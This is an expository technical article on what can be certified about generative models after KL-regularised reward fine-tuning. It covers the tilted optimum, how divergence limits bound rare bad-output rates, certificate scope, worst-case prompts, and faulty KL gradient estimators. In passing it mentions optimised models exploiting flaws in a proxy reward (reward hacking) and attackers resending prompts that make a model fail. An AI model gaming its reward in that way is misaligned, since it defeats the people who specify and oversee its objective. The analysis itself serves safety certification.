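# Distributional guarantees for fine-tuned generative models: what can and cannot be certified after reward fine-tuning

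## Reward fine-tuning and the distribution it aims at

Reward fine-tuning adjusts a generative model, a program that produces text, images, video or molecular structures, after it has learned to imitate a large body of data. Developers score the model's outputs with a number called the reward and train the model to produce high-reward outputs more often. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, from a program that checks answers, or directly from a human judge. The technique became famous with ChatGPT, and developers now apply variants of it to image generators and protein models. Distributional guarantees are mathematical limits on how far fine-tuning has moved the model's outputs as a whole, or on how often a particular bad output occurs.

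### A generative model as a probability distribution

A generative model draws its output at random, so its answers to the same prompt usually differ. For each prompt x, the model is a probability distribution p(y | x) over possible outputs y. Training determines these probabilities, and any change to the model's behaviour is a change in them. When there is only one prompt, the formulas can drop the x.

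The base model, written p_base, is the model at the start of reward fine-tuning. By then developers have usually trained it on examples of instructions and answers, not just raw internet text. The fine-tuned model is the resulting model together with the decoding settings used in deployment, such as the temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the distribution from which outputs are sampled. The definition includes these settings because they change the model's output distribution. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built a temperature below 1 into their base model before training, so that training and later sampling used the same distribution.

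Language models write one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Anyone with the model's weights can therefore compute the probability of any given text. Summing over all possible texts, however, is impractical. In one task of Ziegler and colleagues, the model wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 different outputs.

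Diffusion and flow models, which produce most AI-generated images and video, instead start from random noise and turn it into an output over many small steps. At each step, a network computes the velocity (direction and speed) at which to move the current noisy image. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists token-by-token models as having exact likelihoods and diffusion models as having only a bound or an approximation.

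When a flow follows a deterministic path, the exact likelihood of an image is the density of the noise it came from, corrected for how much the flow stretches and squeezes space along the way. Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, report that one accurate likelihood takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, and the stretching term takes more computation as the number of dimensions grows. They trained a network to predict the accumulated correction in a few steps, which is much faster but replaces the calculation with a learned estimate. Other workarounds add randomness to the sampler so that each step has a simple likelihood. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, argue that the available techniques either are unstable and take too much computation or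 change the sampling process itself.

### Why training includes a penalty

The simplest form of reward fine-tuning would maximise only the average reward, E_p[r]. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a single output has the highest reward, the optimal distribution gives it probability one. A model that could write anything would then write only that text. Better exploration would not prevent this, and neither would a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

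In practice, the reward is also wrong for some outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it at best a proxy for what people want, and a strongly optimised model tends to find outputs where the two differ. A reward model trained on the base model's outputs is most reliable on similar outputs.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

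J(p) = E_p[r] - beta KL(p || p_base).

Here KL(p || p_base) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y) / p_base(y)) over outputs y drawn from p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A larger beta keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the base. Ziegler and colleagues included the KL term because it rewards variety and keeps the model in the range where the learned reward is valid. In their style tasks, they also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic, while the reward covered only style.

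*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge, since it limits how far a faulty reward can move the model but does not correct the reward. Some recent large-scale recipes for training language models to reason drop the penalty, on the argument that a large departure from the base model is welcome if the reasoning improves. The resulting model's distance from its base is still measurable, but it has no finite-beta optimum as a target, and the rest of the mathematics here depends on one.

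### The tilted distribution

With the penalty in place, the best possible distribution has an exact formula. Take the base model, multiply the probability of each output by exp(r(y)/beta), and rescale so that the total is one:

p*(y) = p_base(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

In the tilted distribution p*, the normalising constant Z is the base model's average of exp(r(y)/beta). An output the base model can never produce also has probability zero under p*, whatever its reward.

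The proof needs only algebra and one fact about KL divergence. Take logarithms in the definition of p* and solve for the reward:

r(y) = beta log Z + beta log(p*(y) / p_base(y)).

Now average both sides over any candidate distribution p and subtract the penalty, which is beta times the average of log(p(y) / p_base(y)). The base probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(p) = beta log Z - beta KL(p || p*).

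The first term does not depend on p. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So J has a single maximum of beta log Z, at p = p*. For any other distribution, J is lower by exactly beta times that distribution's KL divergence from p*.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof, which requires Z to be finite, as it is whenever the reward has an upper limit. The paper also traces the formula through control theory and reinforcement learning from 2005 onwards and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. The argument applies to each prompt separately, with its own Z. It also holds for continuous outputs such as images, with integrals in place of sums, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) shows. Lu's beta is the inverse of the one used here, so a large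 value there means a large change.

A model with three possible outputs makes the formula concrete. The base model produces A with probability 0.90, B with 0.09 and C with 0.01, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. For beta = 1,

Z = 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 2.718 + 0.01 × 7.389 = 1.219,

and dividing each term by Z gives the tilted probabilities. For beta = 0.25 the multipliers are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, and Z rises to 35.62.

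| | Reward | Base model | Tilted, beta = 1 | Tilted, beta = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0 | 0.900 | 0.739 | 0.025 |
| Output B | 1 | 0.090 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| Output C | 2 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.837 |
| Average reward | | 0.110 | 0.322 | 1.812 |
| Highest possible J | | | 0.198 | 0.893 |

At beta = 1, fine-tuning shifts the base model's distribution moderately. At beta = 0.25, the output that used to appear once in a hundred draws appears five times in six. This second distribution is the exact optimum of the objective, so the large shift is not due to an optimization error.

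The identity for J also shows how much J falls when a model misses the target distribution. At beta = 1, the unmodified base model has J = 0.110, which is 0.088 below the maximum. This gap equals the KL divergence of the base model from the tilted distribution. At beta = 0.25, a model that has collapsed to producing only C has a reward of 2 and a KL divergence from the base of log 100 = 4.605, so J is 0.849. That is about 5% below the maximum, although the model has lost all its variety.

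Z is hard to compute for a real model. Nobody can sum over every output, and an average over samples from the base model may converge slowly. In the example with beta = 0.25, output C contributes 84% of Z, yet 50 draws from the base model would miss it about three times in five. Developers can train without knowing Z because it is a constant in the objective, but anyone measuring how close the finished model came to p* has to account for it.

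For diffusion and flow models, the penalty is also hard to compute because it contains the likelihood of the output. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that training usually penalises the squared difference between the new and old velocities instead, which constrains the route from noise to image directly but the distribution of finished images only indirectly.

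### Four measures of distance

KL divergence, one of four measures that appear in guarantees about fine-tuned models, depends on the order of its arguments. At beta = 1 in the example, the tilted distribution is 0.124 nats from the base, while the base is 0.088 nats from the tilted distribution.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It lies between 0 and 1, and swapping the distributions does not change it.

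Chi-squared divergence is the variance, under the base model, of the likelihood ratio p(y) / p_base(y). Because the ratio is squared, a few outputs that have become much more likely can dominate the divergence.

A likelihood-ratio cap is a number M such that no output is more than M times as likely under the new distribution as under the reference. The cap must hold for every output, not just on average.

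The distances of the two tilted distributions from the base model, in the three-output example, are as follows.

| Measure | beta = 1 | beta = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base (nats) | 0.124 | 3.67 |
| Total variation distance | 0.161 | 0.875 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.422 | 69.2 |
| Smallest valid cap M | 6.06 | 83.7 |

At beta = 1, the total variation distance is 0.161 because the probability of output A fell from 0.900 to 0.739, and no other event's probability changed by more. In the same step, output C became six times as likely. This increase has little effect on the total variation distance, but the cap reflects all of it. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, especially when the concern is a rare output.

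### What a certificate is

A certificate is a proved statement about a deployed model's output distribution, with its assumptions, scope and probability of error stated. A test score describes only the outputs a tester collected. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 outputs and finds none that leaks private data. The test score is a leak rate of zero. If the draws were independent, a certificate based on them can put the true rate below about 0.3%, with a 5% probability of error. That bound also covers outputs nobody has seen yet, but only for the prompt distribution and settings used in the test.

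Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study a judge, a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They bound how often it errs on answers from one fixed generator. With probability at least 95% over the choice of labelled data, the true error rate is no higher than the bound. The bound combines the judge's error rate on its labelled training data with a penalty for complexity, measured by how many bits it takes to write down the adjustments made in training. The fewer the bits, the less room the judge had to memorise its examples, and the closer the bound can be to the observed error. In one configuration of an 8-billion-parameter judge, the adjustments fit into 80 bits.

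The certificate holds only while the generator's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and distribution of prompts stay the same. If the operator changes any of these in a way that alters the distribution, the certificate must be recomputed. A certificate about a fine-tuned model's own outputs has the same limits, which is why the decoding settings count as part of the model.

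Such a certificate can answer one of three questions.

The distance between the fine-tuned model and the base model matters to an operator who has long experience of the base model and wants to know how much of that experience still applies. Both models are available for inspection, so for language models, measuring this distance is largely a matter of computing likelihoods.

A developer who has chosen a reward and a beta wants to know how far the fine-tuned model is from p*, the tilted distribution that those choices define. The reward and beta alone do not determine this distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the base model. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between defining a target badly and failing to approximate it. A small distance from p* rules out the failure to approximate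 but does not show whether the target was a good one.

A regulator may care only about how often a model produces a specific kind of output, such as a leaked password, a recipe for a poison, or an image of a real person. A sampling test can estimate this rate without a base model, a reward or a beta, but the kind of output must be defined precisely enough for a person or a program to label each sample.

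A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose that C in the example is a harmful output that the reward model overrates, and that training at beta = 0.25 reaches its optimum exactly. The model's total variation distance is then zero from the tilted distribution and 0.875 from the base, and C appears in 84% of draws. If training had changed nothing, the distance would be 0.875 from the tilted distribution and zero from the base, and C would still appear in 1% of draws, which is far too often for some events.

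## Stating the claim: which distance, which event, which prompts

Suppose the base model produces a bad output once in a million draws, much less often than C in the earlier example, and the operator accepts that rate. After reward fine-tuning, the operator knows a limit on the new model's distance from the base in one of the four measures. The highest rate at which the bad output could now occur depends heavily on which measure is limited.

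### From a distance to the probability of an event

Let E be the set of bad outputs, b its probability under the base model, and a its probability under the fine-tuned model. For now there is only one prompt.

By definition, total variation distance (TV) gives the bound a ≤ b + TV, where b is the event's probability under the base model and a is its probability after fine-tuning. This bound is nearly useless for rare events. If b is one in a million, a TV of 0.01 allows a to reach 1%, ten thousand times the base rate. Ruling out even a doubling would require a TV below one in a million.

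For KL divergence, the standard bound is Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ sqrt(KL/2). It limits a to 22% when the KL divergence is 0.1 nat and to 71% when it is 1 nat. At 10 nats the bound is 2.24, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

A sharper bound comes from the data processing inequality: applying the same function to the outputs of two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Choose the function that returns only "bad" or "not bad". Each model then reduces to a biased coin, and

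KL(p || p_base) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 - a) log((1 - a)/(1 - b)).

The right-hand side is the binary KL. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the inequality in the other direction, to show how far a model must move from its base before it reliably solves a problem the base seldom solves. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves the inequality by splitting the full KL divergence into three parts: the binary KL, the divergence between the two models within E, weighted by a, and the divergence between them outside E, weighted by (1 - a). The last two parts are never negative, so dropping them gives the bound.

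Pinsker's inequality follows from the same bound. With b held fixed, the binary KL and its first derivative in a are both zero at a = b, and its second derivative, 1/(a(1 - a)), is never below 4. The binary KL is therefore at least 2(a - b)². If E is the event on which the models' probabilities differ most, |a - b| is the total variation distance. For rare events, Pinsker's inequality is much weaker than the binary KL bound, because it replaces the second derivative with 4, when at a = 0.000001 the actual value is about a million.

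To find the largest a that a given KL allows, solve the binary bound by trial. With b = 0.000001, log(1/b) is 13.816 and log(1 - b) is negligible, so the binary KL is very nearly

13.816a + a log a + (1 - a) log(1 - a).

A KL of 1 nat allows a bad-output rate of about 9.5%, because at a = 0.095 the three terms are 1.312, -0.224 and -0.090, which sum to just under 1. A KL of 10 nats allows about 76%, because at a = 0.763 the terms are 10.541, -0.206 and -0.341. Even 0.1 nat allows about 1.2%, twelve thousand times the base rate, because at a = 0.0119 the terms sum to 0.0999.

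A better proof could not tighten these figures, because some fine-tuned models reach the limit exactly. If fine-tuning multiplies the probability of every bad output by one factor and that of every other output by another, the two dropped terms are zero and the model is at the limit. The tilted distribution has this form when the reward is 1 for bad outputs and 0 for all others. With beta at about 0.067, that reward raises the rate of bad outputs from one in a million to 76%, at a KL divergence of 10 nats.

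Making the event rarer under the base model helps little, because the base rate enters the bound only through its logarithm. The last two terms of the binary KL add up to at least -log 2, so a ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/b). If the base model produced the bad output once in a billion draws, a KL divergence of 1 nat would still allow the fine-tuned model to produce it in about 5.9% of draws. To keep a one-in-a-million event below 16 in a million by KL alone, the divergence would have to stay under about 0.00003 nats.

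Chi-squared divergence is stricter. Write w(y) for the likelihood ratio p(y) / p_base(y), whose average under the base model is 1, and 1_E for the function that equals 1 on bad outputs and 0 elsewhere. Then

a - b = E_base[(w - 1)(1_E - b)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of w - 1 is the chi-squared divergence, and that of 1_E - b is b(1 - b). Hence

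a ≤ b + sqrt(chi-squared × b(1 - b)).

With a chi-squared divergence of 10, the rate of a one-in-a-million event can reach sqrt(10 × 0.000001) = 0.0032, or about 0.3%. This maximum shrinks with the square root of the base rate, so for a one-in-a-billion event it is 0.01%. A common training method, fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs, is similarly conservative. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this method achieves the largest first-order improvement possible within a limit on chi-squared divergence, and that such a limit heavily penalises moving probability to actions that used to be very rare.

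A likelihood-ratio cap gives the shortest proof. If p(y) ≤ M p_base(y) for every output, summing over the outputs in E gives a ≤ Mb. With M = 16 and b equal to one in a million, the probability of a bad output is at most 16 in a million. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) apply this argument to copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Their event is an output substantially similar to a protected work, and their reference is a model that never had access to that work. They express the cap in bits, so M = 16 is 4 bits.

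They also show what a similar result from KL would require. Suppose the likelihood ratio exceeds M only on outputs whose total probability under the fine-tuned model is at most delta. Then a ≤ Mb + delta. With M = 16, b = 1 in a million and delta = 10 in a million, the upper bound on a is 26 in a million. For the bound to be useful, delta must be about as small as the event's probability. KL is an average, so it cannot establish this without a further assumption about how tightly the log likelihood ratio clusters around its mean.

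So far each measure has been given its own value, which makes the comparison uneven. Best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, allows a fairer comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives bounds for best-of-n sampling, including a KL of at most log n - (n - 1)/n and a chi-squared divergence of at most (n - 1)²/(2n - 1). The cap on the ratio of an output's best-of-n probability to its base probability is n, because an output can win only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n p_base(y).

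| Measure | Limit for best-of-16 | Highest rate of the one-in-a-million output that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.779 | 78% |
| KL divergence (binary bound) | 1.84 nats | 16.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | 0.27% |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 16 | 0.0016% |

All four limits hold for the same procedure. If the reward ranks the bad output above everything else, the bad output's actual rate is almost exactly 16 in a million. The cap gives that figure, and the KL bound is about ten thousand times too high.

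A cap of M on the likelihood ratio also limits KL to at most log M and chi-squared to at most M - 1. The reverse does not hold, because both are averages, and a moderate average can hide a huge ratio on a rare output. The exact optimum of KL-regularised training has only a weak cap. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that for rewards between 0 and R, its likelihood ratio can be of order exp(R/beta), while adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this to order 1 + R/beta. At R/beta = 10, the two expressions are about 22,000 and 11. Their definition of chi-squared divergence includes a factor of one half, so a value of 5 in their paper is 10 here. A certificate that quotes a distance should therefore give its definition and units.

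### The matching bound for average scores

Many claims concern an average, such as mean accuracy or mean helpfulness, and for these a KL limit is much more informative. The bound follows from the earlier identity for J. Since J never exceeds beta log Z, for any score r and any positive beta

E_p[r] ≤ beta KL(p || p_base) + beta log E_base[exp(r/beta)].

This beta is a free number and need not be the one used in training. Let m be the base model's mean score, and suppose the score is sub-Gaussian: its deviations from m are no wilder than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. Precisely, log E_base[exp(t(r - m))] ≤ t² sigma²/2 for every t. Setting t = 1/beta gives

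E_p[r] - m ≤ beta KL + sigma²/(2 beta).

The right-hand side is smallest at beta = sigma / sqrt(2 KL), where the two terms are equal, and the result is

E_p[r] - m ≤ sqrt(2 sigma² KL).

With sigma = 1, the mean reward can rise by at most 0.45 at a KL divergence of 0.1 nat, 1.41 at 1 nat and 4.47 at 10 nats. The tilted distribution reaches this bound if the base model's rewards are exactly normally distributed. Mroueh uses the bound to explain why experimenters had found reward rising with the square root of KL. The bound depends on the spread of rewards under the base model, and a better training algorithm cannot exceed it.

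The same argument applied to -r limits how far the mean score can fall. For a quality score between 0 and 1, sigma is at most one half, so a KL of 0.02 nats cannot move the mean by more than 0.1 in either direction. This bound is useful to an operator who wants to know whether fine-tuning has preserved average quality.

It also explains why Pinsker's inequality is so loose for rare events. If the score is 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise, its mean is the bad-output rate, and with sigma = 1/2 the bound becomes sqrt(KL/2), which is Pinsker's bound. That value of sigma fits a fair coin, so the bound doesn't account for the event being rare.

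The sub-Gaussian condition needs checking because, as Mroueh points out, most reward models have no upper or lower limit by construction. For sub-gamma tails, which are somewhat heavier, the upper bound rises to sqrt(2 sigma² KL) + c KL, where c is larger for heavier tails.

### What a certificate must specify

The fields below state the scope of a certificate for an invented customer-service model.

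| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model weights | One stored checkpoint, identified by a checksum |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, reasoning mode off, a fixed system prompt, at most 1,000 tokens |
| Prompts | Independent draws from this year's customer messages, or else every possible prompt |
| Event and judge | The reply contains another customer's address, according to a program that searches the customer database |
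| Error probability | 5% |
| What the probability covers | The limit holds for 95% of possible calibration samples, or else on average over them |

Reasoning mode is on the list because it can change the failure rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested identical weights of Qwen3, a family of open language models, with written-out reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers to harmful requests at all four model sizes, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters.

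A distance measured in one mode may also not hold in another. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 to make their worst failures easier to forecast, with a KL penalty on the first generated token. They measured the distance at that token in the default mode, where the model begins by opening a block of reasoning, and the selected models were at most 0.53 nats from the originals. With reasoning disabled, the distance at the first token of the reply was 6.8 to 14.8 nats. Several of the models could no longer answer ordinary prompts, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum report this collapse and do not count those runs as evidence for their method.

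The event must be defined just as precisely. Latif and colleagues distinguish harmful help in the final answer from harmful help anywhere in the output, because a model can write dangerous instructions while reasoning and then refuse. They also report how often the model gives any answer, so that an empty reply is not counted as a refusal. The definition should also specify the judge, because two judges can produce different rates from the same outputs even if neither makes an error.

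A limit on the probability of each bad output is weaker than the same limit on their total probability. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify that a model will stay within its intended subject. Their certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text separately, because nobody can list all the forbidden texts and add up their probabilities. For a service that handles 10 requests a second and tolerates one failure a year, they suggest a limit of about one in a billion. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year. If a thousand forbidden texts each had a probability of one in a billion, it would produce about 315 failures a year while meeting the limit on every text.

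The error probability is separate from the failure rate that the certificate limits. An operator who issues twenty certificates, each with a 5% error probability, may have to expect one to be false. Choosing the best of several models after seeing the data creates a similar problem unless the bound allows for it. In the judge certificates of Lamb and colleagues, a developer may choose among K configurations after seeing the data by adding log2 K bits, rounded up, to the description length to record the choice.

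Some methods provide guarantees that hold only on average over possible calibration samples. Suppose a developer uses a calibration sample to set the threshold of a safety filter. For nine samples out of ten, the filtered model never fails, and for the tenth it fails on 10% of requests. The average failure rate is 1%, so a certificate for that average rate would be correct. But each developer has only one sample, so one in ten would run a model that fails at ten times the certified rate. A limit that holds with 95% probability over samples would have to be at least 10%.

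### Average prompts and the worst prompt

Suppose a deployment draws its prompts uniformly from a list of a million, and the base model gives a particular bad output with probability one in a million on every prompt. The fine-tuned model behaves exactly like the base model on 999,999 of the prompts and always gives the bad output on the remaining one. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats on that prompt and 0.0000138 nats averaged over the list.

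An auditor who applies the binary KL bound to prompts and outputs together can certify a bad-output rate of at most about 10 in a million. The certificate is correct, since the true overall rate is 2 in a million, but anyone who sends the one bad prompt gets the bad output every time. At 10 requests a second, that prompt would arrive by chance about once every 28 hours. Once a user has published it, it may arrive arbitrarily often.

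For the same model, the total variation distance averaged over prompts is about one in a million, which is as uninformative as the average KL. The average chi-squared divergence is about 1, because the divergence on the bad prompt is 999,999. The smallest cap valid on every prompt is a million, so a certificate with a cap of 16 on every prompt would exclude this model.

A bound on the average failure rate does limit how common failure-prone prompts can be. If the overall failure rate is at most 10 in a million, then at most one prompt in 50,000, weighted by how often users send each one, can fail more than half the time. That may suffice for users who are not looking for failures. Lamb and colleagues allow attacks in the sample, provided that later prompts, including attacks, come from the same distribution. An attacker who finds a prompt that works and keeps sending it breaks that condition.

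Testing more prompts helps only up to a point. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a chat model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompts, while a deployment that receives ten billion would include about a hundred. They also prove that the distributions of risk scores in testing and deployment can have a small KL divergence and still differ greatly in the worst cases. A risk score measures how close the model comes to failing on a prompt. In their construction, test scores become 2.7 times rarer with each additional point. The score that one prompt in a million exceeds can then be 10 points higher in deployment than in testing while the KL divergence stays below 0.00004 nats. A limit on how many times more common high scores are in deployment than in testing does control this gap.

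Emde and colleagues make the worst-case claim directly: their limit holds for every possible prompt, including ones that an attacker designs. Their reference is a small model trained only on the intended subject, which never sees the prompt, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit. (The sampling procedure that enforces it belongs with the other methods for limiting likelihood ratios.)

When the reference model sees the prompt, a cap that holds on every prompt still allows outputs that the prompt makes likely under the reference model. Vyas and colleagues consider a user who pastes a text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. Even a model that never trained on the text will copy it, so a cap relative to that model allows the fine-tuned model to copy it too. They regard this as reasonable for copyright, much like pasting into a word processor. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*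 (2025) proves that a model can meet their definition and still enable verbatim copying. The same problem arises with other harms. If a prompt raises the base model's failure rate to 10%, a cap of 16 allows the fine-tuned model to fail every time. The figure of 16 in a million applies only to prompts on which the base model's rate is at most one in a million, so an operator who claims it for every prompt also needs evidence about the base model on every prompt.

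## What KL-regularised training of a language model leaves unproved

Much of the distance guarantee for p*, the optimum of KL-regularised training, does not carry over to the deployed model. The training objective includes a distance from the base model, and p* has an exact formula, but that formula describes the best of all possible distributions. The deployed model is a network whose training ended after a finite number of steps.

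### From the optimum to a trained network

Write p_theta for the output distribution of a network with weights theta. The identity for J converts the network's shortfall into a distance:

beta KL(p_theta || p*) = beta log Z - J(p_theta).

The developer can estimate J(p_theta) from the model's own outputs, by averaging the reward minus beta times the log likelihood ratio, and can plot it during training. But beta log Z is unknown, so a curve that has levelled off may lie at the maximum or far below it. (Bounds on Z require separate sampling after training.)

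In the three-output example at beta = 0.25, suppose training never samples output C and settles on the best mixture of A and B. J rises from 0.110 to 0.440 and stays there, which looks like convergence, but the maximum is 0.893. The model is 1.81 nats from the tilted distribution and never produces C, which should make up 84% of its draws.

Training can also be slow when the model's outputs earn similar rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient for a prompt is small whenever the penalised reward varies little across those outputs, even if a rare output would score much higher.

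Sampling noise can also keep training from reaching p*. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trained a model with 100 possible outputs, few enough to compute p* exactly. With a correct gradient estimate, the distance from p* fell and then levelled off above zero. The final distance was smaller when each step used more samples. The shortfall may also never reach zero for GRPO, a popular training algorithm discussed below, if the learning rate and the number of samples per step stay constant, according to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

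### A penalty is not a limit

The penalty makes distance from the base model costly but sets no maximum. A weak limit does follow from the objective. If training has not lowered J below its starting value, then E_p[r] - beta KL(p || p_base) ≥ E_base[r], and therefore

KL(p || p_base) ≤ (E_p[r] - E_base[r]) / beta.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give a version of this bound for the exact optimum. If the learned reward lies between -R and R, the KL divergence is at most 2R/beta.

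At typical settings, the bound on KL divergence is too large to be useful. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, has had a default beta of 0.04 for GRPO, which gives a bound of 25 nats when rewards are between 0 and 1. Making a one-in-a-million output certain takes only 13.8 nats, so the bound doesn't rule that out. A developer who wants to keep the divergence within a budget has to measure it and stop or reject the run if it exceeds that budget.

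Some developers also replace the reference model during training with a recent copy of the model being trained. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each phase between replacements reaches its optimum, it multiplies the distribution by another factor of exp(r/beta), so k phases produce the tilted distribution for beta/k. In the three-output example, four phases at beta = 1 end at the distribution for beta = 0.25. No phase moves the model more than 0.31 nats from its own reference, but the final model is 3.67 nats from the base. A logged KL is therefore informative only if the log also identifies the reference.

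### Two estimates of KL and their gradients

Training estimates the KL penalty from samples. For an output y drawn from the current model p, let s = p_base(y) / p(y). The two common estimates are

K1 = -log s and K3 = s - 1 - log s.

K1 is the log likelihood ratio, whose average is the KL divergence by definition. K3 has the same average because s averages 1 over the model's outputs, as long as the model can produce everything the base model can. K3 is also never negative and usually varies less. For the tilted distribution at beta = 1, K1 is -0.20 on output A, 0.80 on B and 1.80 on C, while K3 is 0.02, 0.25 and 0.97. Both average 0.124 nats, but the standard deviation is 0.58 for K1 and 0.23 for K3.

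Training needs the gradient of the KL, the direction in which a change of weights would increase it fastest. For any estimate k, the product rule gives

grad E_p[k] = E_p[grad k] + E_p[k grad log p].

The first term accounts for the change in k on a fixed output, and the second accounts for the change in how often the model produces each output. If a developer adds k to the loss, which the software differentiates, training uses only the first term because the software treats the sampled outputs as fixed. If the developer subtracts k from the reward, training uses only the second term because the software treats rewards as fixed numbers. An unbiased estimate of KL can therefore give a biased gradient.

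For K1, the base model's probabilities do not depend on the weights, so grad k = grad log p. The first term is then

E_p[grad log p] = sum of p(y) × grad p(y) / p(y) = grad (sum of p(y)) = grad 1 = 0.

Putting K1 in the loss has no effect on average at any beta and only adds noise. The second term is therefore the whole gradient of the KL, so putting K1 in the reward is correct.

K3 in the loss does pull the model toward the base, but by reducing KL(p_base || p), the divergence with its arguments swapped. Its additional term, s - 1, has gradient -s grad log p, which averages to minus the sum over y of p_base(y) grad log p(y), the gradient of KL(p_base || p). Tang and Munos point out that the pull comes entirely from this term, which has an average of zero and was added to reduce variance. Multiplying the term by any number leaves the estimate of KL unbiased but multiplies the pull by the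 same number.

Putting K3 in the reward gives the remaining part of the gradient, grad KL(p || p_base) - grad KL(p_base || p). Training then penalises KL(p || p_base) but rewards KL(p_base || p), which grows without limit as the model stops producing outputs that the base model produces. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient.

A third estimate, K2, is half the square of log s. It is a biased estimate of KL, but its gradient is correct when it is used in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid with the value of K3 and the gradient of K2. The hybrid works only when the samples come from the current model, because K2's gradient is also biased when they come from an older copy.

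Tang and Munos found faulty KL gradients in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. They found another error in code that adds up a KL loss token by token. Each token affects which texts can follow, and therefore how much the two models differ later in the text. A gradient that assigns each token only its own KL omits this effect.

### What the four configurations do in practice

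Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They first used a small model of binary sequences, whose true gradient they could calculate, and confirmed that only K1 in the reward was unbiased. They then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems with beta set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. These runs always sampled from the current model.

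| Configuration | Average gradient of the penalty | Training of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best test scores |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of beta for Qwen, and at all but 0.1 for Llama |
| K3 in the reward | Correct gradient minus that of the swapped KL | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| K3 in the loss | Token-level KL with its arguments swapped | Stable, with lower test scores |

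At beta = 0.05, training with the K1 estimate in the reward gave higher scores than training with K3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. In another Qwen experiment at beta = 0.1, using either estimate in both the reward and the loss also beat using K3 in the loss alone.

Large training runs often save time by generating samples with slightly outdated copies of the model. When they do, none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with such samples, two configurations, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, still stabilised training, but the other two did not.

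*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a similar failure in language models that refine a whole text over several passes. With K1 in the loss, the model drifted unchecked and the estimated KL became negative. A true KL divergence is never negative, so a negative average estimate in a training log is a sign of a faulty estimate or too few samples.

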